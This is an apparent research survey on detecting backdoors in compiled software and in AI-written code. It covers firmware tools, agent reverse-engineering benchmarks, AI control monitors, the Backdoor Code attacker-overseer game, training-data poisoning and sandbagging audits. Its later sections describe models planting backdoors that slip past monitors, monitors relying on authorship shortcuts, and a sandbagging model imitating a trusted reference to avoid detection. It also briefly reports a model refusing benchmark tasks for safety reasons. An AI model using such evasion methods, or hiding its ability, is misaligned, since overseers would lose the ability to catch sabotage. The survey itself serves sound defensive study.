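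For the first step, HumIDIFy uses only the readable text in a program and the names of functions that the program shares with others. These stay much the same across processors and compilers, while the machine code changes. For example, a program that contains the text `GET / HTTP/1.1` is probably a web server. The researchers labelled 419 programs by hand, using 24 labels, and trained a classifier on them. They then ran it on programs from 700 more firmware images, added the ones it classified with at least 90% confidence to the training data, and trained it again, for eight rounds in all.

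The second step uses a profile for each label. A simplified one for web servers looks like this:

```
web server = uses TCP
             and does not use UDP
             and may read or write files
             and opens no outgoing connections
```

TCP and UDP are two standard ways to send data over a network. HumIDIFy checks for UDP by searching the compiled code for a call that opens a network connection with the value that selects UDP. If a program violates any part of its profile, HumIDIFy reports it to a human analyst.

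The classifier chose the right label for 96.45% of 451 programs from another 100 firmware images. This figure measures how well the tool identifies a program's type, such as web server or file server, which is only the first step in detecting a backdoor. Thomas and colleagues tested detection itself on two programs, a web server and a remote-login server, to which they had added remote-control backdoors. HumIDIFy flagged every compiled version of both and passed the originals, but two programs are far too few to estimate recall.

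The researchers also ran HumIDIFy on 50 randomly chosen firmware images, which contained 15,507 programs. It classified 425 distinct programs with at least 90% confidence, and 392 of those labels (92%) were right. It flagged nine of those 392. One was a web server used in Tenda routers, and it contained a backdoor that earlier research had documented. Two other web servers had an undocumented interface that gave privileged access to anyone who could already run commands on the device. The other six seem to have been harmless. One of them, for example, was a web server that sent its log entries over UDP. Nobody checked all the unflagged programs, so the share of hidden functions that the tool missed is unknown.

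A profile like this cannot reveal a secret password, because a web server that accepts one still uses the network like any other web server. *Stringer* (Thomas, Chothia and Garcia, 2017), a second tool by the same researchers, addresses this problem by measuring how much of a program's behaviour depends on matching a fixed piece of text.

Stringer first finds the functions that compare text. Firmware often lacks function names, so the tool recognises them by how the program uses them: they take at least two inputs, one of which is usually fixed text, and the result decides which branch the program follows. Stringer then lists, for each block of the control-flow graph, the sequences of fixed text that an input must match to get there. Each block adds to the score of each text in its sequences:

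```
added score = n × ln(1 + p / d)

n = number of instructions in the block
p = share of the block's sequences that include this text
d = number of links into the block
```

Suppose a secret password leads to a block of 20 instructions that the program cannot reach any other way. Then *p* and *d* are both 1, and the block adds 20 × ln 2, or 13.9, to the password's score. If an ordinary path also leads to the block, *p* falls to one half and *d* rises to 2, so the block adds only 4.5. A function's score is the sum of its texts' scores.

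Thomas and colleagues ran Stringer on about 2.45 million programs from 7,590 firmware images, searched its reports for words such as "admin" and "root", and examined promising functions by hand. They reported three backdoors, all with fixed login details: one in a Q-See video recorder, one in a Ray Sharp recorder for security cameras, and one in a TRENDnet router. Stringer ranked the function with the backdoor third among the 15,669 functions in the Q-See program. The Ray Sharp backdoor was already known. Thomas and colleagues wrote that they could not calculate a false-positive rate because too few suitable backdoors were public.

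### A successor that runs the program

Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues (2025) rejected the TRENDnet finding in *ROSA*. They examined the same code and concluded that the fixed login details were a harmless workaround for users who had left their own blank. They also tested Stringer on 17 backdoors, seven from real products or attacks and ten that they had planted. Stringer found part of the trigger in only four, and an analyst had to check an average of 308 pieces of text per program. They could not test HumIDIFy because no working version was still available.

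The tool ROSA uses fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. ROSA records which system calls each input causes, meaning the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. For example, two wrong passwords should both lead to an error message. If one of them starts a new program instead, ROSA reports it.

ROSA needs no clean copy of the program, because it compares the program's responses to similar inputs. It collects typical inputs for one minute, then fuzzes for up to eight hours, comparing the program's response to each new input with its response to a similar one from the first minute. It found each of the 17 backdoors in at least one run, took an hour and a half on average, and left about seven inputs for an analyst to check. ROSA missed one router backdoor in all ten runs, but found it in seven of ten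 after Kokkonis and colleagues supplied more suitable starting inputs.

In every failed run, the fuzzer never produced the trigger. A method that analyzes the code itself does not need to produce the trigger, but Stringer's results show how much such a method can miss when it looks for only one type of trigger.

### AI agents that search for backdoors

Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. AI agents can now do some of this work with the same software that human analysts use. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) introduced BinaryAudit, a benchmark from the software company Quesma. They planted backdoors in real open-source network programs, including the web server lighttpd and the remote-login (SSH) server Dropbear. The agents received compiled programs and free analysis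 tools such as Ghidra, and in most of the detection tasks had to give the address of the function that contained the backdoor.

Nineteen of the 33 tasks involved malicious code, eight used clean programs, and six only tested whether agents could operate the tools. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 49% of the detection tasks. Across all models, 28% of the results on clean programs were false alarms. Grabowski and colleagues say a practical malware detector would need a false-alarm rate below 0.001%, because most software is safe.

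They also caution that the planted backdoors were fairly obvious and a skilled person could find them relatively easily. They left out programs written in Go because the free tools could not handle them, and expect better results with commercial tools.

Opus 4.6 sometimes found the right code but misclassified it. In one task, seven added lines made dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, run any command that arrived in a certain type of network packet. The model located the function and identified that it ran commands, but attributed this to dnsmasq's legitimate feature for running scripts, without checking where the command came from. A code property graph could have helped because it can record a data link from the packet to the command.

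The newer ranking in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also detected 49% of the backdoors, with false alarms on 17% of clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, detected 46% with no false alarms. A model can therefore detect about half the backdoors without a high false-alarm rate. But the test included only eight clean programs, too few to establish a false-alarm rate near 0.001%.

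The results for individual tasks help explain the difference. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.2-codex-xhigh* shows that GPT-5.2-Codex missed all three login backdoors in Dropbear in every attempt. According to Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, Opus 4.6 found two of the three in 67% of attempts, but raised false alarms in most attempts on the two clean versions of Dropbear. It had to name the right function to succeed, so it was not simply guessing, but it seems to have flagged login code readily.

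The ranking is already dated. One of its newest entries, GPT-5.4, came out in March 2026, according to Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5.4*.

### Newer models on unfamiliar programs

In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a harder benchmark, SRE-Bench. It uses 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines, written from scratch so that no model could recognise them from its training data. These were compiled into 262 binaries, many with added protection against analysis, with six tasks for each.

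The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra completed all six tasks on 149 (82%) of the 181 binaries for which it produced a gradable result. It often refused to work on the others for safety reasons. GPT-5.6-Sol did so on 31.5% of its graded binaries, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 26.9% of its own.

Four of the programs are games that come close to a test of hidden functionality. Each contains six behaviours that the player manual does not mention and that never occur in normal play. An agent has to work out from the compiled code what triggers each one and submit a series of moves that sets it off. GPT-5.6-Sol found an average of 3.6 of the six, and Fable 5.1 found 2.7. GPT-6-Astra had no graded results on the games in the public test.

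In an internal test with no safety restrictions or spending limit, GPT-6-Astra solved all but two of the 262 binaries (99.2%) at least once in four attempts. Since 64 of the binaries are games, it must have found all six hidden behaviours in at least 62 of them.

The SRE-Bench results are much stronger evidence than BinaryAudit that agents can recover hidden functions from compiled code, but the agents knew there was a hidden function to find. SRE-Bench includes no games without one, so it does not measure how often an agent would report a hidden function that does not exist. Spence and colleagues also note that a user without the private grader would have to work out which of the four attempts was right. For 69 of the binaries, GPT-6-Astra succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

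The weaker models in the benchmark seem to have relied heavily on function names left in the binaries. Removing these names from the unprotected binaries cut the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% but did not change GPT-6-Astra's score. Compiler optimisation, which causes similarity tools a lot of trouble, barely affected the four strongest models.

Program size may still be a problem. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) found that reading a whole binary at once is feasible for many programs but becomes unreliable as they grow, and real programs can have millions of lines.

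### VirusTotal's production run

VirusTotal, Google's service for scanning suspicious files, has an AI system that gives a Gemini model a summary of each file in a single request, rather than the whole program. The summary contains selected functions, readable text and the names of outside functions the file uses. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025), the company's own account of its product, describes a run on all 9,981 Apple programs that VirusTotal first received on 18 October 2025.

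The AI system flagged 164 files as malicious, while more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. The system did not flag 30 files that Microsoft's engine had wrongly reported, and Microsoft later corrected the error. It flagged nearly 100 files that no antivirus engine had flagged. These included at least two clear cases of malware, one of which stole login details for Adobe software through a fake login window. Many others were less clear-cut, such as adware and game cheats, and at least one was harmless.

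Quintero and colleagues do not report how many of the 164 files were truly malicious, or how many malicious files the system missed. Even if all 164 had been false alarms, the false-positive rate would have been about 1.6%, provided that most of the day's files were harmless. This is far below BinaryAudit's 28%, but BinaryAudit's clean programs were complex network servers, while many of VirusTotal's files were probably simple or plainly harmless. Purpose-built malware may also be easier to recognise than a few malicious lines in a legitimate program.

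### Comparison with an earlier version

In these searches, the analyst had no copy of the program known to be clean. An analyst who has one needs to explain the differences between the two copies rather than judge the whole program.

In 2011, attackers replaced the official release of the file server vsFTPd with a version that gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with a username containing a smiley face. The previous clean release was available for comparison, but the two versions differed by 1,407 lines in five files, and most of the changes were unrelated to the backdoor.

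*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents LILY, a tool for this situation. Like ROSA, LILY fuzzes the program and records system calls, but it also runs the previous version. It raises an alarm only if an input causes a combination of system calls that is new since the previous version and unusual for the new one. It runs the new version on test inputs saved from earlier versions to determine what is usual.

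Kokkonis and colleagues tested each condition separately on 432 harmless commits (individual changes to a codebase) and 50 harmless releases:

| Condition for an alarm | False alarms, commits | False alarms, releases |
|---|---|---|
| New since the previous version | 10% | 58% |
| Unusual for the new version | 14% | 20% |
| Both | 0.2% | 4.3% |

A difference from the trusted version was a poor sign of a backdoor on its own, because it raised an alarm in more than half of the test runs on honest releases. When LILY required both conditions, it still detected the backdoor in 90% of runs on commits and 83% of runs on releases, with ten minutes of fuzzing each.

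After an alarm, LILY searches the source code differences for the cause. It keeps only the changed lines that ran during the suspicious behaviour and led to the unusual system calls. For vsFTPd, this reduced the 1,407 changed lines to seven. Some other releases differed by about two million lines, but the reports still averaged no more than a dozen. Source comparison therefore worked well for locating a backdoor once the program's behaviour had raised suspicion.

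These results come from only 13 backdoors, ten of them artificial, in a benchmark that the same group built. LILY also cannot detect backdoors in code that the fuzzer never reaches. Across 337 commits that changed code, the fuzzer reached only about 32% of the changed lines on average. When the researchers contaminated the saved test inputs, detection fell to 54% for commits and 46% for releases. A stricter mode restored detection, but false alarms rose to 3% and 18%.

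### The xz backdoor and reproducible builds

Neither ROSA nor LILY was tested on the best-known recent case, the 2024 backdoor in the xz compression software. Only someone with the attacker's private key could trigger that backdoor, so a fuzzer would have had practically no chance of doing so.

Most Linux systems include xz, and on some of them the SSH server loads xz's compression library. A contributor who had become a co-maintainer of xz added code that would have let anyone with a particular key run commands through that server. An engineer found the code after noticing that logins had become slightly slower.

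Most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. Nothing in the repository activated it. The release archive, which Linux distributors download and compile, also contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. This script extracted the hidden code and built it into the library.

A file-by-file comparison of the archive with the repository would have shown the extra script. But release archives normally contain generated scripts that developers leave out of the repository, so an extra file did not look strange. A checker would have had to regenerate the scripts from trusted sources and compare the contents.

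Reproducible builds, a related safeguard, ensure that anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets a bit-for-bit identical binary. If a distributor's binary differs from an independent build, someone may have tampered with it during compilation or delivery. Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the xz backdoor, because the altered script was in the source archive, and independent builds made from that archive in the same way would have produced the same backdoored library. A build from the repository alone would have lacked the backdoor, so comparing it with a build from the archive could have revealed the tampering.

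Two other attacks show how much it matters where malicious code enters. In 2010, attackers replaced the release package of the file server ProFTPD with a malicious one. In 2021, others added a backdoor to the repository of the programming language PHP, where developers caught it before any release.

| Attack | Archive compared with repository | Two builds from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| ProFTPD, 2010 | Would show the added code | Would match |
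| PHP, 2021 | Would match if made from the altered repository | Would match |
| xz, 2024 | Would show the altered script, among ordinary differences | Would match |

### Why new code has no trusted original

If an agent writes a program from scratch and the first version of the source contains a backdoor, every later check will compare against a repository that already has the backdoor. The release archive and every independent build will match the repository, and all of them will contain the backdoor.

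When an agent changes existing code, the previous version can serve as an original only for the parts meant to stay the same. If someone asks for a new way to log in, the login code has to change, and comparing it with the old version does not show which new lines the request required. LILY's second condition helps with this, but it relies on test inputs from earlier versions, which a new program does not have.

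HumIDIFy and ROSA can work without an earlier version of the program, but their developers did not test them on backdoors written by AI agents. A reviewer could also compare the program with the user's request, but a request for "a login page" rarely lists everything the page must not do.

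## Tests on backdoors and deliberately weak work from AI models

Researchers studying sabotage by coding models often use programming contest problems, because each comes with a clear specification and a set of tests. They ask a model for a solution that passes the tests but gives a wrong answer on one input the model chooses. A monitoring system then has to tell the backdoored programs from honest ones by scoring how suspicious each program is.

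### A graph network that compares two solutions

A 2026 forum post describes the most direct test of structural comparison on such programs. A strong, untrusted model writes a solution, and a weaker, trusted model writes a second one as a reference. The test converts both into code property graphs and uses a small graph matching network to search the reference for a counterpart to each part of the untrusted solution. A hidden trigger should stand out because the reference contains nothing like it.

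The network caught 70% of the backdoors at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest programs. A Qwen language model with 72 billion parameters, given both programs and the task description, caught 8% at the same false-positive rate. The network received only the graphs, and its classifier has about 0.7 million parameters.

The post lists several limits. All the programs were in Python and came from one dataset. The author did not test the network on a second dataset or against an attacker who knew how it worked. The network also missed some backdoors that changed only one value (9%, according to the author), because such a change does not alter the graph's shape.

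According to the post, reviewers can also use the network's attention weights to see which lines caused an alarm. The post gives no figures for how often those were the right lines, and the weights that Li and colleagues plotted were a poor guide when two graphs did not match.

### Where the programs came from

The author attributes the missed backdoors to changes in a single value, which leave the two graphs with the same shape. This happens only if the submission is otherwise a copy of the reference, since two separately written solutions would rarely have the same graph. At least some of the backdoored programs may therefore have been edited copies of the programs they were compared with.

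If the backdoored programs were edited copies of their references, the test would still be useful, since a reviewer often has the previous version of a file. But it would be much easier than comparing two independent solutions. And if the honest programs were not also edited copies, the network could have learned that a very close match means a backdoor.

The author writes that the network learned to distinguish trusted from untrusted code, but it is also unclear whether this means telling honest code from backdoored code or the weaker model's code from the stronger model's. The author doesn't say how many programs were in the test or who wrote the honest ones.

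*Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (Debsarkar and Nahata, 2026) reports that in a public dataset built for this kind of test, people wrote all the honest solutions and language models wrote all the backdoored ones. Authorship can therefore reveal which solutions are backdoored. The post's experiment used the contest-problem setting of ControlArena, a collection of test environments from the UK AI Security Institute, but the post does not make clear whether its programs came from the public dataset.

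To see how much this gives away, they trained a simple classifier that only counts words and pairs of words in the code, ignoring comments. Its AUC on the standard test problems was 0.806, higher than that of 20 of the 24 language models another researcher had tried as monitors. The median model scored 0.610. The classifier had an advantage because it had trained on other problems from the same dataset.

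A second classifier used only each problem's difficulty, description length and number of tests, with no code, and still scored 0.766. Models can plant a backdoor more easily when a problem has few tests. When a backdoor failed, the dataset included the human solution to that problem as an honest example. The problems with working backdoors therefore had about 21 tests on average, compared with 39 for the others.

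Debsarkar and Nahata then had Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, write its own honest and backdoored solutions. They replaced the earlier honest and backdoored solutions with these, one set at a time, and retrained the word-counting classifier on each combination. The table shows its AUC on 99 problems.

| Honest code written by | Backdoors written by | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| People | Older models | 0.789 |
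| People | Sonnet 5 | 0.953 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older models | 0.905 |
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 5 | 0.749 |

The classifier did best when Sonnet 5 had written only one side of the comparison, but if it had recognised only authorship, it would have scored about 0.5 in the last row. Prompt wording explains part of the rest of its performance, since the AUC fell to 0.693 when Sonnet 5 wrote its honest solutions from nearly the same prompt as its backdoors. The classifier probably also detected some real triggers, because its strongest signs of a backdoor included `if` and `==`, which often appear in an added special case.

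A graph network could use the same shortcuts. For example, 67% of Sonnet 5's backdoored programs put their code in a function called `main`, compared with 38.5% of its honest ones. Removing all the names from a syntax tree does not hide this difference. Debsarkar and Nahata do not show that any published monitor relies on such shortcuts, and the forum post does not show that its network did. A recall of 70% is hard to interpret until someone rules out these shortcuts.

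The problem may extend beyond contest programs. In four of five ControlArena settings where agents carry out longer tasks, character count alone helped separate honest from harmful work, with an AUC of up to 0.802.

### Whether a stronger language model would also fail

The post's author argues that a larger language model would not do better than Qwen, because the weakness comes from reading code as text. Testing only Qwen cannot establish this, since the result may reflect Qwen's ability, the way it gave its scores, or the prompt. Prompt wording made a large difference in Zhu and colleagues' tests of clone detection.

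Qwen may have missed some backdoors because its scores were too coarse. An example in the post suggests that it rated suspicion from 0 to 10, which produces many ties. Suppose that 3% of honest programs score 8 or more and 1% score 9 or more. To flag less than 2% of honest programs, the threshold has to be 9, so every backdoor that scores 8 is missed. A network that produces finely graded scores does not have this problem. The post does not report AUC, which would have shown whether Qwen ranked the programs badly or only scored them coarsely.

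Newer evidence also goes against the claim. Debsarkar and Nahata used Sonnet 5 as a monitor and gave it the problem description and the code, but no reference solution. At a 2% false-positive rate, it caught 77% of the older models' backdoors on the 99 problems. This shows that a language model can catch most backdoors of this kind by reading the code as text. It does not show that Sonnet 5 is better than the graph network, because the programs may differ from those in the forum post.

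Sonnet 5 does not seem to have relied much on who wrote the code. Its AUC was 0.944 when humans wrote the honest solutions and 0.966 when Sonnet 5 wrote them, a difference within the noise of repeated scoring.

It appeared to do far worse on its own backdoors, catching only 37%. Much of this gap came from faulty labels. The dataset counts a backdoor as working if the program's output differs from an honest solution's on the chosen input. Nobody had checked whether the problem's rules allowed that input, and any output is acceptable for an input the rules forbid. Of the 172 backdoors in the standard test set, 17 worked only on forbidden inputs and another 7 failed a public test.

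Debsarkar and Nahata checked both sets of backdoors and found 54 problems on which both were real. On these problems, Sonnet 5 caught 78% of the older models' backdoors and 61% of its own. The difference is barely distinguishable from zero, and the 2% false-positive threshold depended on just two of 99 human solutions. Any recall figure at such a low false-positive rate, including the forum post's, needs to be based on many honest programs.

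### Language models as attackers and overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether better models also hide backdoors better, in a larger experiment called the Backdoor Code game. One language model, the attacker, received a correct solution to one of 225 contest problems. It had up to five attempts to add a backdoor that worked on an input of its choice while the code still passed the tests. Another model, the overseer, then read the code without its comments and judged five times whether it contained a backdoor, with the majority deciding the verdict.

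Engels and colleagues summarised the results with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two ratings gives the chance that the overseer wins:

```
chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))
```

Each model had one rating as an attacker and another as an overseer. An overseer has a 50% chance of winning against an attacker with an equal rating, and a 9% chance against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers plotted both ratings against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and fitted lines to the points.

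The attackers' and overseers' ratings both rose with general ability, but the attackers' rose faster. From these trends, the researchers estimated that oversight would succeed 10.0% of the time if the attacker's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's. This estimate already allows for a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one that then becomes the next overseer.

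The estimate extrapolates beyond the data. The strongest and weakest of the 14 models were only 274 points apart, and even the best attackers won at most about half their games against the weakest overseers. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer models may not follow the same trends.

The stronger attackers won because more of their backdoors worked, and an attacker that produced no working backdoor lost automatically. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to escape the overseer. Sonnet 5's results are weak evidence to the contrary, since its real backdoors may have been somewhat harder to catch.

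Writing a working backdoor is still difficult in this kind of test. Debsarkar and Nahata took one attempt per problem from Sonnet 5, and only 14 of the 623 programs that passed the public tests gave a different answer on the intended input.

The game is a limited comparison for structural methods. As Engels and colleagues describe the scoring, it counts only backdoored programs, so an overseer that flagged everything would win every game that reached it. They also say that the backdoors were often obvious to people, while real attacks can span several files. The experiment did not include a structural tool. Each attacker edited an existing solution, so a structural tool with access to that solution could have listed the changes.

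### Models and training data that someone has poisoned

Other researchers study models that an outsider has poisoned by adding malicious examples to their training data, so that they later write harmful code. In some attacks, the model does so only when the user's request contains a secret phrase.

*Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqRank, a method for finding text that recurs across a model's results. It makes ten versions of one request by inserting a different snippet into each, then collects the ten results. The snippets change most of the model's output, but the malicious fragment should remain in most of the results if the secret phrase is still in the request. FreqRank then finds the fragments that several results share, keeps the ten longest and sorts those by how many results contain them.

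The researchers tested this on nine poisoned models, built from two small open models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three summarised code and six wrote it. The malicious fragment came first in the list in 69% of cases and was in the top five in 98%. With three variations of the request instead of ten, the fragment was in the top five in about 81% of cases. Sorting by length alone put the fragment first in 33% of cases.

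FreqRank compares text, not program structure. It also treats what the programs have in common as suspicious, whereas comparison with a reference usually treats the differences as suspicious. This works when a poisoned model repeats itself, as each model did in the tests by inserting the same phrase every time. For code, that phrase was a pointless division by zero. But an agent that writes a backdoor to fit one codebase has no reason to repeat it.

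Borana and colleagues note that FreqRank may also miss a backdoor that deletes a line, since no repeated fragment appears. Their main detection test used only requests that contained the secret phrase, so the 98% does not measure false alarms. Any set of similar programs shares some fragments, and a person still has to recognise the malicious one.

A defender who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples before training. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested three ways to do this when the attack uses no secret phrase. The poisoned examples kept an ordinary task description but replaced the secure program with an insecure one that did the same job.

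Two of the methods use the model's internal representations of the examples. Spectral signature analysis searches for examples whose representations stand out along the main directions of variation, and activation clustering splits the examples into two groups and treats one as suspect. Neither worked well, with best F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.40, both when a fifth of the data was poisoned. On clean data, one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples.

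Neither method compares program structure directly, but one of the three models, AST-T5, receives syntax trees as part of its input. It gave the best result for activation clustering but not for spectral signatures, so the trees did not consistently help. All three models were small and old, and larger ones may represent code in ways that better separate poisoned examples from clean ones.

The third method does use structure. Semgrep, a widely used code scanner, matches programs against syntactic patterns for known kinds of weakness. Improta kept the dataset at 1,200 examples and replaced more of the secure ones at each step.

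| Share poisoned | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 91 of 1,200 | – |
| 5% | 35 of 60 | 80 of 1,140 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 73 of 120 | 62 of 1,080 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 149 of 240 | 38 of 960 | 0.70 |

Semgrep's F1 rose mainly because there were more poisoned programs to find. Its recall rose only from 58% to 62%. Its false alarms also fell. If the rest of the data stayed the same, 53 of the original 91 false alarms came from the 240 secure programs that poisoned ones later replaced. Semgrep would then have flagged 62% of the insecure versions and 22% of their secure counterparts, but only 4% of the other clean programs. Its alerts therefore often depended on the kind of task rather than the flaw.

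The insecure programs also contained recognised types of vulnerability, for which Semgrep had rules. No general rule matches code that gives a wrong answer on one chosen input, as in the contest tests.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) describes CodeTracer, which starts from a harmful completion and looks for the training examples that caused it. It compares behaviour by having a separate language model judge whether each candidate contains the same unsafe logic, since a poisoned example may express that logic in different syntax. The method can only be used once a harmful completion has been found.

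### Predicted execution traces

*The Double Life of Code World Models* (Sahoo, 2025) tested a method that needs no second program as a reference. The method rewrites a program in several ways that should not change its behaviour, then asks a language model to predict each version's execution trace, a step-by-step record of each variable's value. It scores how well the traces agree in length, values at each step and final output, and rejects the program if agreement is too low.

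The idea is that a hidden function will make the predictions inconsistent. The method generates variants by changing the program's form, but it compares predicted behaviour, so it is not a structural method.

With 3 to 20 variants per program, the method detected 81.7% to 86.7% of the 60 malicious programs, but it also flagged at least 39 of the 40 harmless ones. Across runs, it flagged 83.8% of malicious programs and 98.8% of harmless ones, so at these thresholds a harmless program was slightly more likely to be flagged. Sahoo calls the false-positive rate unacceptable and suggests that errors in the predicted traces are one cause. A language model may mistakenly predict different traces for two equivalent programs.

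The paper also argues that the number of attempts an attacker would need grows exponentially with the number of variants. This argument assumes perfect predictions, which the experiment did not have, and it does not imply fewer false alarms.

Simple checks on the same 100 programs did better:

| Method | Malicious programs flagged | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious text | 51.7% | 0% |
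| Complexity of the syntax tree | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| Predicted traces | 83.8% | 98.8% |

The complexity check, a crude structural measure, flags a program if its syntax tree has an unusual number of branches and loops for its size. It caught nearly as many malicious programs as the traces did and raised fewer false alarms, though still far too many. The text search looked for patterns such as commands that run other programs and the word "BACKDOOR". It found half the malicious programs, which suggests that many of them were obvious, so even these results may overstate how well these methods find backdoors that someone has tried to hide.

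### Deliberately weak work

A model that sandbags may add nothing to its program that a structural comparison could detect. The comparison can still reveal a missing check if the reference program contains it, but the reference must be at least as good as the work the model could have done. If a weaker model writes the reference, it may leave out the same check or choose the same slow algorithm, and the two programs will match. Results from a better reference can be hard to interpret, because a fast program may share little structure with a slow one, as in Ye and colleagues' example. A large difference from a fast reference could therefore mean that the model did weak work deliberately, that it could not do better, or that it solved the problem in another way.

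No published study appears to have tested structural comparison on sandbagged code. The nearest substantial experiment, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested models' performance, not the structure of their code.

In that experiment, one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the five deliberately underperformed on at least one set of tasks, and the organisers could restore their full ability with a secret password to confirm this. The other three were honest, though two of them had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The tasks included programming, science questions and security challenges. The investigators could also compare the models with a weaker one that they knew was honest.

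In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models further. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and recommended deploying only one model, which was a sandbagger. Their most successful method, a set of probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, flagged that model, but they did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

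In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to bring out the hidden ability of the sandbagger they had missed. They ran out of time for the other sandbagger, but a later test showed that the same approach would have worked.

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it, because honest models also improved with training. One gained 10 percentage points on science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 on a group of reasoning tasks. Most models came to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly, since their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the demonstration. Even after training the models, the investigators classified only two of the five correctly.

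The size of an improvement could also be misleading. Training raised the second sandbagger's score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13, so training had apparently taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had hidden. The experiment used only a few models, which the organisers had directly trained to underperform. The organisers caution that real sandbagging may be harder to undo.

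Two of the five models show why comparing a model's work with a weak reference's would be an unreliable test for sandbagging. The sandbagger that the investigators recommended had learned to imitate the weaker model that served as their trusted reference. When they used language-model agents to compare its work with the reference's, they found nothing suspicious. One of the honest models was a copy of the same reference, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The investigators were 95% confident that it was sandbagging, partly because they expected more from a model of its apparent size. Both models would have produced work much like the reference's, although only the first could have done better.

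## Structural comparison as a monitor of coding agents

A detector that misses some sabotage can still be useful if it helps people choose which code to read. AI control is the effort to limit the harm an AI model could do even if it meant to do harm. Control schemes commonly use a monitor to score how suspicious the model's work is, and people review the highest-scoring work. According to Redwood Research's *AI Control*, evaluators can test such a scheme by measuring whether a model can get around it, without needing to know whether the model would want to.

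*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), states that language models now commonly monitor agents by reviewing their actions, their written reasoning, or both. A structural monitor would instead score each piece of code by how its structure differs from a reference.

### False alarms when sabotage is rare

Suppose coding agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software, and 10 of the changes contain sabotage. A monitor with 70% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, like the graph network in the forum post, catches 7 of the 10. It also flags about 200 of the 9,990 harmless changes, so only 7 of its roughly 207 alarms point to sabotage.

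| False-positive rate | Recall | Sabotage caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 7 | 200 | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 30% | 3 | 10 | 23% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

```
share real = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

b = share of changes that contain sabotage
r = recall
f = false-positive rate
```

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this rule to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. It concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. It gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick people.

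The second row of the table assumes that recall stays at 70% when the operator tightens the threshold. Recall usually falls, because some sabotaged changes score below the new threshold too. The 30% in the third row is invented. The forum post gives the network's recall only at a 2% false-positive rate, so its recall at 0.1% is unknown.

A small test cannot show that a monitor's false-positive rate is very low. A monitor that raised no false alarms on 99 honest programs, the number in Debsarkar and Nahata's main comparison, could still have an underlying false-positive rate of about 3%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester would have to run the monitor on about 3,000 honest programs without a false alarm.

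A monitor's usefulness also depends heavily on how common sabotage is. If 1 change in 10,000 contained sabotage, a monitor with 70% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would raise about 200 false alarms per 10,000 changes and have a 70% chance of catching the one bad change. About 0.35% of its alarms would be real.

A monitor could still save a lot of work when only 3.4% of its alarms are real. Reviewers who read the 207 flagged changes would expect to find 7 of the 10 sabotaged ones, compared with 0.2 if they read 207 changes at random. At 15 minutes per change, reading the flagged changes would take about 52 hours, and reading all 10,000 would take 2,500. But a reviewer who dismisses about 29 harmless changes for every sabotaged one may start to dismiss the sabotaged ones too. The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore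 a detector. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* likewise says that responding to every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Much lower false-positive rates are possible in some settings. At LILY's rates on commits, a monitor would catch 9 of the 10 sabotaged changes here and raise about 20 false alarms, so 31% of its alarms would be real. But LILY compares behaviour, and its tests covered few backdoors.

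### What a structural monitor needs

A structural monitor needs a reference for every task. The previous version can serve as the reference for an edit, but a new program needs one written for it. *A non-LLM structural monitor for catching code backdoors*, the forum post, used a weaker, trusted model to write the reference. That suits contest problems, because a weaker model can solve many of them and the tests can confirm its solutions. Companies probably use their strongest models for work that weaker models do badly, so good references would be hardest to get for the most demanding tasks. The post does not report how often the weaker model's solution was wrong, or what the network did in those cases.

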